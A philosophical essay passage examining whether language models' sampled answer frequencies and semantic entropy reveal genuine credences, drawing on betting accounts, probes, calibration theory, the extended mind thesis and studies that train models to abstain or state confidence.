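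Keeling and Street take experiments with probes as some evidence that models have credences. Probes can predict from a model's activations, with better than chance accuracy, whether a sentence is true. But the activations could carry this information without representing belief. If a model had desires, for example, and tended to want things that were true, a probe that detected its desires would also predict truth. A model might also represent sentences as simply true or false, whereas credences come in degrees. Keeling and Street give little weight to models' own reports, because a model trained to mimic human language would probably claim to be confident of things whether or not it had credences. They conclude that it is plausible that models have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive.

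In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) discuss the wider dispute between inflationists, who accept at least some claims that language models have mental states, and deflationists, who are more sceptical. Even if the inflationists are right, it does not follow that a count of answers measures a credence.

### From "Yes" to a credence

A bridge principle connects something we can measure to a credence. Keeling and Street consider three, all based on the probability that a model answers "Yes" to a question such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Absolutely", 0.20 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.08 for irrelevant words such as "triangle".

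| Bridge principle | What it equates with the credence | Credence in Fincher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Additive | Probability of "Yes" and its equivalents | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Normalised | Affirmations as a share of affirmations and denials | 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 |

The simple principle doesn't count "Absolutely", which affirms the proposition as clearly as "Yes" does. The additive principle counts it, but the probabilities of the affirmations and denials then add up to only 0.80, because the rest goes to other words. The normalised principle excludes words like "triangle" because they express no attitude to the proposition, but it also excludes "Probably", which does express one.

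To include "Probably", we would have to decide how strongly it affirms the proposition. If it counts as a full yes, the credence is 0.78. If it counts as seven-tenths of a yes and three-tenths of a no, the credence is 0.74. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses. They add that a model can give different probabilities if we instead ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", so any principle for inferring a credence also has to favour one wording over another.

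Repeated sampling has the same difficulties. Grouping answers by meaning adds up the frequencies of equivalent responses, as the additive principle does, and discarding refusals rescales the frequencies of the rest, as the normalised principle does.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend what is in effect the normalised principle. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of every response that assents to a proposition $p$, including long ones like "I couldn't agree more", and let $ds(p)$ be the total for every response that dissents. The model's credence is then

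$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

They leave out expressions of confidence on purpose. In their view, "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it" combines an assent with a comment on the speaker's own state, and only the assent should count. They want to check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence, and the check would be partly circular if those expressions helped to determine the credence.

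This answers Keeling and Street's objection for "I am quite sure that he did", but less well for "Probably", which contains no plain assent. Suppose a model gives "I'm not sure" a probability of 0.95, "Yes" 0.04 and "No" 0.01. The formula assigns the model a credence of 0.8, the same as for a model that answers "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20%. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the formula to what they call revealed belief, because the formula would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

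### The law of large numbers

Keeling and Street accept that sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off may avoid distorting the model's probabilities. They still object that we lack a positive reason to treat even undistorted frequencies as evidence of credences, though they leave open that someone could find one.

Some researchers write as though statistics justified inferring a credence from a frequency. In *SePer*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure how much a retrieved document helps a model answer a question. They sample answers with and without the document, group them by meaning and compute the probability of the correct answer in each case. They call this probability the model's belief in the answer. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.8 with the document, the document's utility is 0.5. They state that, by the law of large numbers, the frequency of responses converges to "the model's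 belief distribution".

The law of large numbers guarantees only that the frequencies converge to the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. Treating these probabilities as the model's credences requires a separate assumption, which we can't test by drawing more samples.

Dai and colleagues also define a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer with probability 1. By this definition, a quiz contestant who is only 60% sure that Fincher directed a film, and so always says "Fincher", would count as knowing who directed it. Dai and colleagues' score may still be a good measure of how much a document changes a model's answers, which could be all that a developer needs.

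### Four cases

We can test the inference from frequency to credence on cases where we stipulate what the agent believes.

| Case | Frequency of the top response | Is the agent in doubt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names any French river | 0.3 | No |
| Always says "I don't know" | 1 | Yes |
| Is 60% sure and always gives its best guess | 1 | Yes |
| Imitates a divided population | 0.6 | Not necessarily |

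A model asked to name any French river might answer "Seine" and "Loire" 30% of the time each, "Rhône" 25% and "Garonne" 15%. The entropy is 1.35 nats, but the model could be certain that all four rivers are in France. Its credences in those four propositions would then add up to 4, whereas answer frequencies can't add up to more than 1. We could avoid this problem by limiting the inference to questions with exactly one right answer. Matta and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a credence by assuming that all the correct answers to a question belong to one semantic class.

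A model that always responds "I don't know" has an entropy of 0, however uncertain it is. Its refusals have a frequency of 1, but that isn't a credence in any answer to the question. If we discard the refusals, no answers remain, and Hofweber and colleagues' formula would divide zero by zero. We could instruct the model to guess, but that would change the prompt, and we would need to explain why its guesses reveal a credence it already had when it declined to answer.

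Even when a question has one right answer and the agent always answers, frequency can differ from credence. If the contestant who is 60% sure of "Fincher" scores a point for each right answer, she does best to say "Fincher" every time. Under this scoring, a rational agent's answer frequencies match her credences only if she is certain or her best answers are tied. So the more consistently a model gives the answer in which it has the most credence, the worse its frequencies measure its credences.

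The imitator, by contrast, can vary its answers without being in doubt. Suppose 60% of the people in a town think Sydney is the capital of Australia and the rest think it is Canberra. A pollster who knows the right answer acts out a hundred typical interviews. She says "Sydney" 60 times because the townspeople disagree. A language model's training encourages it to reproduce how people write, so if it learned from divided sources, its answers could vary for the same reason.

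Limiting the inference to suitable questions excludes the case of the rivers and, if we set refusals aside, the model that declines to answer. It doesn't exclude the contestant or the imitator, because their answers misrepresent what they believe even when the question is ordinary. To rule out those two cases for a real model, we need some account of what its credences are and how they lead to its answers.

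### Betting

On an account that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a credence is roughly a disposition to bet. This gives the right result for the contestant, who says "Fincher" every time but wouldn't pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film. On this account, inferring a model's credence from the frequency of an answer assumes a lot, because the model isn't accepting odds when it answers, and the frequency doesn't determine the price at which it would bet on that answer.

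We could offer models bets directly, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that a model can't receive the winnings and might not care about money if it could. Economists also elicit credences from people by paying them according to a rule that gives them the highest expected payment if they state their true credence. One such rule pays $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if a person states a credence of $x$ and the proposition is true, and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein think this method fails for models for the same reason.

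Even with people, a bet can disturb what it is supposed to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's credence in a proposition can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that she will fall asleep quickly tonight, but knows that worry would keep her awake if she bet on it. She would refuse odds that her credence seems to justify. With language models, the offer of a bet becomes part of the prompt, so it can change the output distribution we wanted to measure.

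Some philosophers conclude that degree of belief can't be analyzed in terms of bets or preferences. They treat it as a primitive concept, which we don't define in other terms but accept because it belongs to our best theory of rational belief and decision. On this view, we couldn't define a model's credence as an answer frequency. To justify inferring one from the other, we would need a theory of how credences produce answer frequencies, just as physicists justify using a thermometer with a theory of how temperature produces the reading.

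### Interpreting behaviour

David Lewis proposed that we attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of the person as a whole. This requires some charity. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Lewis thought we should even attribute to someone the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training.

On this approach, answer frequencies are one kind of behaviour among many. The question is whether a single set of credences explains both these frequencies and the model's bets, decisions and stated probabilities.

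Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked for 16 outputs: one numerical probability, two ratings on a scale, and thirteen decisions, such as whether to vote the player out if this were the last round.

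Twelve of the decisions formed four sets of three equivalent versions. In one set, a model had to act if the probability was above a third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to accept a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. An agent that maximises its expected score should make the same decision in all three versions. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

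Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case, $z$, could account for all 16 outputs. They interpret $z$ as the model's degree of belief. In one version of their analysis, the probability of acting depends on $z$ and on the threshold $\tau$ in the instructions:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The slope $\beta$ measures how sharply the model switches from not acting to acting as $z$ passes the threshold, and $\alpha$ allows for a general tendency to act.

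This worked well for the most capable models. When Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some of a model's outputs, they could rank its other outputs correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Replacing $z$ with a pair of numbers brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions depended more on the form of the instructions. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined for it.

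These results support the claim that capable models have something like credences, but they count against inferring those credences from frequencies. The table shows how often the model would act if $z$ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.

| Slope $\beta$ | Frequency of acting |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

The frequency equals the credence only when the slope is 1. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting whenever $z$ is above a threshold, which corresponds to a steep slope. In this they resemble the contestant who always gives her best guess. Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance they got by inferring $z$ from all the other outputs. If they are right, asking a capable model for a probability may reveal its credence better than counting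 its decisions.

The evidence is limited to outputs about a yes-or-no question with the relevant information in the prompt, whereas semantic entropy is mostly used on open questions that a model answers from memory. A calculator of kidney disease risk could also pass the test if it computed one score per patient and derived every output from that score. An interpretationist might accept that the calculator has a very simple belief, but a mentalist would want to know more about what happens inside it. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

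They also found that credences differed between chains of thought. They had two models, a Gemma model and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the chains. If each chain leaves the model with a different credence, the answer frequency over many chains mixes several credences, and the model may not hold a credence equal to that frequency after any of them.

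### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can identify a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. They recommend looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and they propose four standards for counting it as belief-like. A state can meet these standards to varying degrees.

| Standard | What the internal state must do |
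| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer |
| Coherence | Roughly obey logic and probability, and survive rewording |
| Uniformity | Work the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects |
| Use | Help to determine what the model writes |

An answer frequency is a count of a model's outputs, so it isn't an internal state that could guide them. At best it is evidence of such a state. Frequencies carry information about accuracy, but in tests they have violated some rules of coherence, and it is unclear how much of the incoherence comes from the model and how much from the measurement.

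Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why it is hard to tell a belief from an imitation. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect what a model believes. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. More varied sentences wouldn't remove every such coincidence, because on settled questions "true" nearly always coincides with "accepted by scientists" and often with "believed by most Westerners".

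If a model's internal state represents what most people would write, it will look like a representation of truth on any question that most people get right. To distinguish the two, we need questions whose usual answer is false.

### Do people answer by sampling?

If people's judgements were samples from their beliefs, we might have more reason to think the same of a model's answers. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Vul and Pashler took this as evidence that people hold a distribution of possible answers and that each guess is a sample from it.

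Vul and three colleagues argued in 2014 that when thinking takes time, an agent can do best by deciding after a few samples, or even one. In 2016, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that the brain draws samples without ever calculating probabilities, and that the small number of samples explains some of the errors people make when judging probabilities.

Language models are analogous in that self-consistency also improves their accuracy by combining several answers. This improvement shows that the answers' errors are partly independent, but not that the answers come from a distribution of beliefs. Averaging two readings from an unreliable thermometer also improves accuracy when their errors are partly independent, even though a thermometer has no beliefs.

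Even if people do sample from their beliefs, how often they choose an answer needn't equal their credence in it. Suppose each sample a man draws has a 0.7 probability of being Canberra and a 0.3 probability of being Sydney, and he answers with whichever city he draws more often. With one sample he says "Canberra" 70% of the time, with three samples 78%, and with nine samples 90%. To infer his credence from how often he gives each answer, we would need to know how many samples he takes.

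Keeling and Street suggest that a person with a credence of 0.95 may report figures close to 95% when asked repeatedly how confident they are, so the typical report could indicate the credence even if no single report does. This is plausible, but it concerns reports of confidence rather than answers to the question itself, and someone who is 95% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* doesn't name another director 5% of the time.

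The comparison also fails because it assumes the point in dispute, which is that a language model's probabilities reflect beliefs about the subject of the text. Psychologists who propose sampling theories start with people, who have beliefs about airports, and suggest how those beliefs produce guesses. A language model's samples come from its probabilities for the next token in a text. Models are better subjects than people in one respect, since a person may remember her first guess, while a model starts every new conversation in the same state.

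### Does calibration supply the missing reason?

The most promising candidate for Keeling and Street's missing reason is Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are calibrated when they answer directly. This explanation connects answer frequencies to how training shapes a model.

Pre-training favours probabilities that match the true frequencies. An agent with a credence of 0.6 that the next word is "Fincher" and 0.4 that it is "Coppola" would therefore expect the lowest penalty from giving the two words exactly those probabilities. This is the property that economists look for in a payment rule. Unlike the quiz contestant, she would not do best by always favouring her best guess, because the penalty is infinite if she gives "Coppola" a probability of 0 and it comes next. If a program then draws answers with the probabilities she gave, it will return "Fincher" 60% of the time,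 which matches her credence. Herrmann and Levinstein's worry about payment doesn't apply, because the training algorithm changes the weights whether or not the model cares about a reward.

The explanation also involves the right kind of internal state, the network's advance estimate of how likely its answer is to fall in each semantic class. This estimate would affect what the model writes, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires. A defender of sampling could therefore argue that, in a base model, the frequency of an answer reflects an internal estimate that training has pushed towards the right value, and that we can't require more of a credence.

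The sceptic's best reply is that the estimate concerns the model's own answer rather than the correct one. The training penalty also depends on which text comes next, so a model that imitates the spread of opinion in a divided population can do as well on it as one that honestly expresses its own beliefs.

Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration theorem applies to any way of grouping answers. Suppose half the reference answers in a quiz book are single words and the other half are full sentences. A base model that gives each style a probability of 0.5 could be calibrated about style through the same mechanism that makes it calibrated about cities. But variation between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" doesn't reflect any doubt about Australia's capital. So calibration alone isn't enough to make a frequency a credence about the world.

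A defender could answer that a forecast about a text and a belief about the world sometimes have to agree. A student who trusts the answer key to a geography test should be as confident that the key says Canberra as she is that Australia's capital is Canberra. If a base model takes its prompt to come from a reliable source, its forecast of the next words might equal its credence in what they state. A sceptic can reply that the forecast also changes with the source. A good base model should give "Sydney" more often under the heading "Mistakes that tourists make about Australia", but we have no reason to think that its credence that Sydney is the capital has risen. We would need to know which author's claims match the model's credences before we could tell which prompt reveals them.

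For Hofweber and colleagues, this is a reason to doubt that base models have beliefs. They distinguish beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness. A man who falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has a defective belief, but nothing has gone wrong if he only imagines it. They argue that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text have to fit the text, which they can do even when they are false. Training that rewards truthful answers could give these states a new purpose and make them beliefs, as could a camera that connects the model to its surroundings or training text selected for being true.

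Herrmann and Levinstein reject the inference from what a system is trained for to how it works. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein would count such a model's internal states as beliefs if they met their four standards, but Hofweber and colleagues would still deny that a state is a belief if its only purpose is to predict text.

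The argument from calibration applies to base models, because their training pushes frequencies towards probabilities, but according to Hofweber and colleagues these models generally don't have beliefs. On their view, models with further training are better candidates for having beliefs, but rewarding correct answers encourages these models to repeat their best guess, which makes many of them overconfident. Herrmann and Levinstein's position is more favourable to sampling, since it allows a base model to have both beliefs and calibrated frequencies. Even so, showing that the two correspond would require evidence about the model's internal states.

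An experiment could help to separate belief from imitation. Researchers could choose questions on which most sources repeat a mistake that the model has the information to correct, then estimate the model's credence in each answer from its bets and other decisions, as Smolin and Wilder do. If the answer frequencies followed these credences rather than the share of sources that give each answer, we would have some reason to infer credences from frequencies. Frequencies that followed the sources would instead be a forecast of what people write.

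## Is an uncertainty computed outside the model still the model's own?

Even if a model's answer frequencies followed its credences, including on questions where most sources repeat a mistake, its semantic entropy would still be computed outside the model. To get 0.90 nats for the question about Australia's capital, one program runs the model in ten separate conversations, a second compares the answers, and a third counts them. Each run produces one answer without access to the other nine, and the calculation doesn't use the model after the tenth answer.

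This suggests the objection that the score isn't the model's uncertainty, because an agent's uncertainty is a state of that agent, and the score exists only in the program that does the counting, not in any run of the model.

### The thermometer

The spread in a model's answers can belong to the model even if the figure that estimates it, 0.90, exists only in the counting program. In the same way, a patient's temperature is his own even though a nurse reads it from a thermometer. It also doesn't matter that no single run contains the spread, just as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is biased even though no single toss contains the bias.

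The analogy is weak because a patient's temperature doesn't depend on the thermometer. A mercury thermometer and a digital one should agree closely, and if they don't, at least one is wrong. A formula converts Fahrenheit readings to Celsius. With sampling, the same weights can give Canberra a frequency of 0.60 at a sampling temperature of 1 and 0.78 at 0.5, and the same ten answers can have an entropy of anything from 0 to 1.50 nats, depending on the clustering rule. Two researchers who get different figures may both have measured correctly, and in general no formula converts one figure into the other.

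A defender can answer that many ordinary properties are relative to conditions. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 90°C on a mountain 3,000 metres high, yet its boiling point at each pressure is a fact about water. Similarly, the weights $\theta$ fix an answer distribution for every combination of a prompt $q$, decoding settings $d$ and a clustering rule $B$:

$$\pi = F_\theta(q, d, B)$$

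The researcher chooses $q$, $d$ and $B$, and the weights determine the result. On this view, the model has the whole function $F_\theta$ rather than a single spread for a question, and each experiment measures one value of that function.

The weights do fix a model's semantic entropy, but this does little to show that the entropy is the model's own uncertainty. The weights also fix how often the model's answers contain an even number of letters, and nobody would call that frequency the model's doubt. Similarly, a coin's bias is a real property of the coin, but the coin isn't in doubt about anything. Keeling and Street presume that a model's credences, if it has any, are in its weights, but many other things are in the weights too.

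### Four things that "the model's own" could mean

People who ask whether an uncertainty is the model's own may have any of four conditions in mind.

| Condition | What it requires | Does sampled uncertainty meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | The weights determine it, given a prompt, settings and a clustering rule | Yes |
| Stable | Reasonable procedures give similar results | Sometimes |
| Available | The model's own processing can draw on it | Partly |
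| Used | It affects what the model does | Probably, for one-token answers |

A patient's temperature belongs to him in all four ways. It is a fact about his body, good thermometers agree on it, his nervous system responds to it, and he sweats as a result, even if he can't say what it is. But a temperature isn't a belief, so a state can belong to a system in all four ways without being a credence. Showing that the state is a credence would require one of the further arguments about what credences are.

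How stable the measured uncertainty is depends on the question and on how closely we require measurements to agree. If each question has only two possible answers, each a single token, changing the temperature alters the answer frequencies but never which of two questions looks more uncertain. With longer answers, temperature can change that ranking, and changing the clustering rule or the wording of the question can change it too.

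The evidence on whether this uncertainty is available to the model itself is mixed. Phillips and colleagues could partly predict a model's sampled answers from its activations, but a separate network made the predictions. Models are bad at describing their own answer distributions unless they first see some samples. According to *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a model may express its confidence by reading out a hidden state, or it may have no reliable source of confidence until it explores several possible answers.

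If exploration is necessary, a model could do it within a chain of thought by trying several answers and comparing them. The objection about separate runs wouldn't apply, since one run would contain both the attempts and the comparison. But each attempt could depend on the ones before it, so the tally wouldn't estimate the same distribution as ten independent conversations.

### Does a model act on its confidence?

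The best evidence on whether a model uses its confidence comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and did so more often when its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, rescaled by the researchers to match its accuracy, was about 77%. Each answer was a single token, so repeated sampling would estimate the same probabilities, and the result therefore bears on answer frequencies too.

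Confidence predicted these decisions much better than the difficulty of the question did, but it left most of the variation unexplained. GPT-4o's stated confidence also helped predict when it would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. They conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. If so, an answer frequency is at best a partial measure of whatever guides the decision.

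To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They computed a vector from the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

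This shows that the vector affects the decision, but it is less clear that the vector represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. A vector that represented only a tendency to decline would also separate the groups and have the same effect. A follow-up analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it counted any fall in the probability of declining as part of that shift. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before giving the model the option to decline, but it shows only a correlation.

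### Giving the score to a user or to the model

A score calculated from repeated samples can be used in three ways. A program can show it only to the user, a program can add it to the model's prompt, or developers can train the model to state or act on it. In the first two cases, the score is still calculated outside the model, but some philosophers would say it could still be part of the model's mind.

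In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. They give four conditions for counting a notebook entry as a belief, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary.

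| Otto's notebook | Score shown only to the user | Score added to the model's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He consults it regularly | The model never does | Only if the program supplies a score every time |
| He can get at the information easily | No | Yes, during that conversation |
| He accepts what it contains automatically | No | Depends on the model |
| He endorsed the information in the past | No | No, since other programs computed it |

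A score shown only to the user meets none of the conditions for extending the model's mind. If it extends anyone's mind, it extends the user's, since the user looks at it before deciding whether to trust an answer. A score in the model's prompt comes closer to meeting them, particularly if the program supplies one for every question and the model reliably becomes more cautious when the score is high.

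The main objection to using these conditions is that doing so assumes there is already a mind to extend. Otto has beliefs and desires, and the conditions are meant to test whether his notebook is part of the same mind, but whether a language model has beliefs is disputed. A heating controller connected to a weather service might use the forecast constantly, get it easily and accept it without checking, but few people would say it has beliefs about the weather. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the argument even for Otto, because a tool can affect a mind without being part of it.

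Another problem is that the score is about the model's answers, whereas Otto's note is about the museum. A model that accepted the score would at most come to believe that its answers vary. It might then reasonably become less confident that the capital is Canberra, as a witness might after learning that she had told the police three different stories. But the score would be evidence that led to a new credence, not a measurement of one the model already had.

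### Training a model to refuse

With training, the finished system no longer needs the outside calculation. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question from Meta's Llama 3 8B. They trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer" if the semantic entropy was above a threshold, and to give its usual answer otherwise. The trained model then needed only one run per question.

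A model could avoid every error by refusing everything, so Tjandra and colleagues used a score that also penalises lost right answers. If a model gets $C$ of $D$ questions right and $I$ wrong, and refuses the rest, its accuracy-engagement distance is

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (D - C)^2}{2D^2}}.$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong scores 0.40. If it learns to refuse 20 of the questions it got wrong and 5 it got right, its score improves to 0.35. The table shows average scores when either of two other models, Llama 3 70B or DeBERTa, judged which sampled answers meant the same thing.

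| Answers and test questions | Before training | Llama as judge | DeBERTa as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences, familiar datasets | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.411 |
| Short answers, familiar datasets | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.427 |
| Sentences, new datasets | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.432 |
| Short answers, new datasets | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.482 |

With Llama as the judge, training reduced the distance by 4% to 10%. The paper's headline figure of 30.1% is relative to an earlier method that trained on the entropy of exact wordings. That method made the model much worse on sentence-length answers. Tjandra and colleagues needed an answer key to choose the best of nine entropy thresholds, though not to create the training examples.

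With DeBERTa as the judge, training made the model worse on sentence-length answers. The clustering rule began as a way to measure the model, but here it helped determine the model's new weights and therefore which questions it refused. Training can also hide the spread of answers it was based on, since a model that always refuses a question has a semantic entropy of 0 on that question.

### Training a model to state its confidence

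Other researchers train models to express uncertainty measured by sampling in words. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) teaches a model to add labels such as "high confidence" to its answers, based on how often sampled answers share the same meaning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does something similar with hedging phrases, and aims to leave the distribution of the underlying claims unchanged. This aim matters to whether the uncertainty is the model's own, because if training changes how the model answers, a report based on its earlier answers may be wrong about the trained model.

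*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) compared two training targets for GPT-4.1 mini. One was the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer. The other was this share corrected for accuracy, so if answers with 90% agreement were right only 70% of the time, the target was 70%. The table gives the AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence on new questions from the same datasets.

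| Questions | Before training (AUROC, ECE) | Agreement as target | Corrected target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | 0.52, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.31 | 0.68, 0.05 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.53, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.76, 0.04 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75, 0.41 | 0.85, 0.23 | 0.83, 0.08 |

Training the model to state either the raw or the corrected agreement among its sampled answers made its stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Only the corrected target made it well calibrated, because raw agreement was overconfident. The corrected version is better for users, but the correction comes from an answer key, so the version trained on raw agreement is closer to a report of the model's own answer distribution.

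Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. On the three datasets in the table, training raised its chance of picking the question with more consistent sampled answers from 0.57–0.68 to 0.72–0.75. It also improved on new datasets about medicine, law and common misconceptions. This is evidence that some information about consistency is available to the model before it answers, at least after training.

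However, training on these comparisons did not improve the confidence the model stated for single questions, and training on single questions did not improve the comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learned two separate routines instead of a better way to use one signal. But there may be one signal, which each kind of training taught the model to express only in a particular format. Training on both tasks together improved stated confidence on the new datasets more than training on single questions alone.

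A less successful attempt is *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), which used Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli sampled ten answers per trivia question and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned experiment kept only questions whose most common sampled answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In an unplanned second attempt with all 2,000 questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with shuffled targets stayed at chance.

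The model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7% in the second attempt. The model nearly always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and was right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. Despite the paper's title, the targets measured accuracy, not consistency. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times got a target of 5%, whereas self-consistency would have given it 100%.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats calibration as a kind of self-description. Before answering, the model states the probability that it will be right, and a scoring rule compares that probability with how often it is right over repeated samples. The paper notes that this training also requires an outside source of correct answers. Like the P(IK) training of Kadavath and colleagues, it would teach a model to predict whether its answers will be correct, rather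 than how they are distributed.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) goes further and changes the answer distribution. It uses reinforcement learning to reward each response for a combination of correctness and agreement with the other samples, without training the model to state a confidence. The resulting spread of answers is in the weights, like any other. But it partly reflects the developers' decision about how often the model's answers should agree, so it would be odd to treat it as a doubt the developers found already in the model.

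In a model trained to state its confidence or refuse, a single run produces the output, so the original objection no longer applies. As with a probe, though, the output could depend on the type of question instead of the model's own state. For example, the model could learn to refuse all questions about obscure footballers. Researchers could check this by teaching the trained model the facts about one such footballer without training it further on confidence. If its stated confidence rose as its answers became more consistent, that confidence would seem to depend on what the model had learned. If the model still stated low confidence while giving the right answer every time, it would probably be responding to the type of question.
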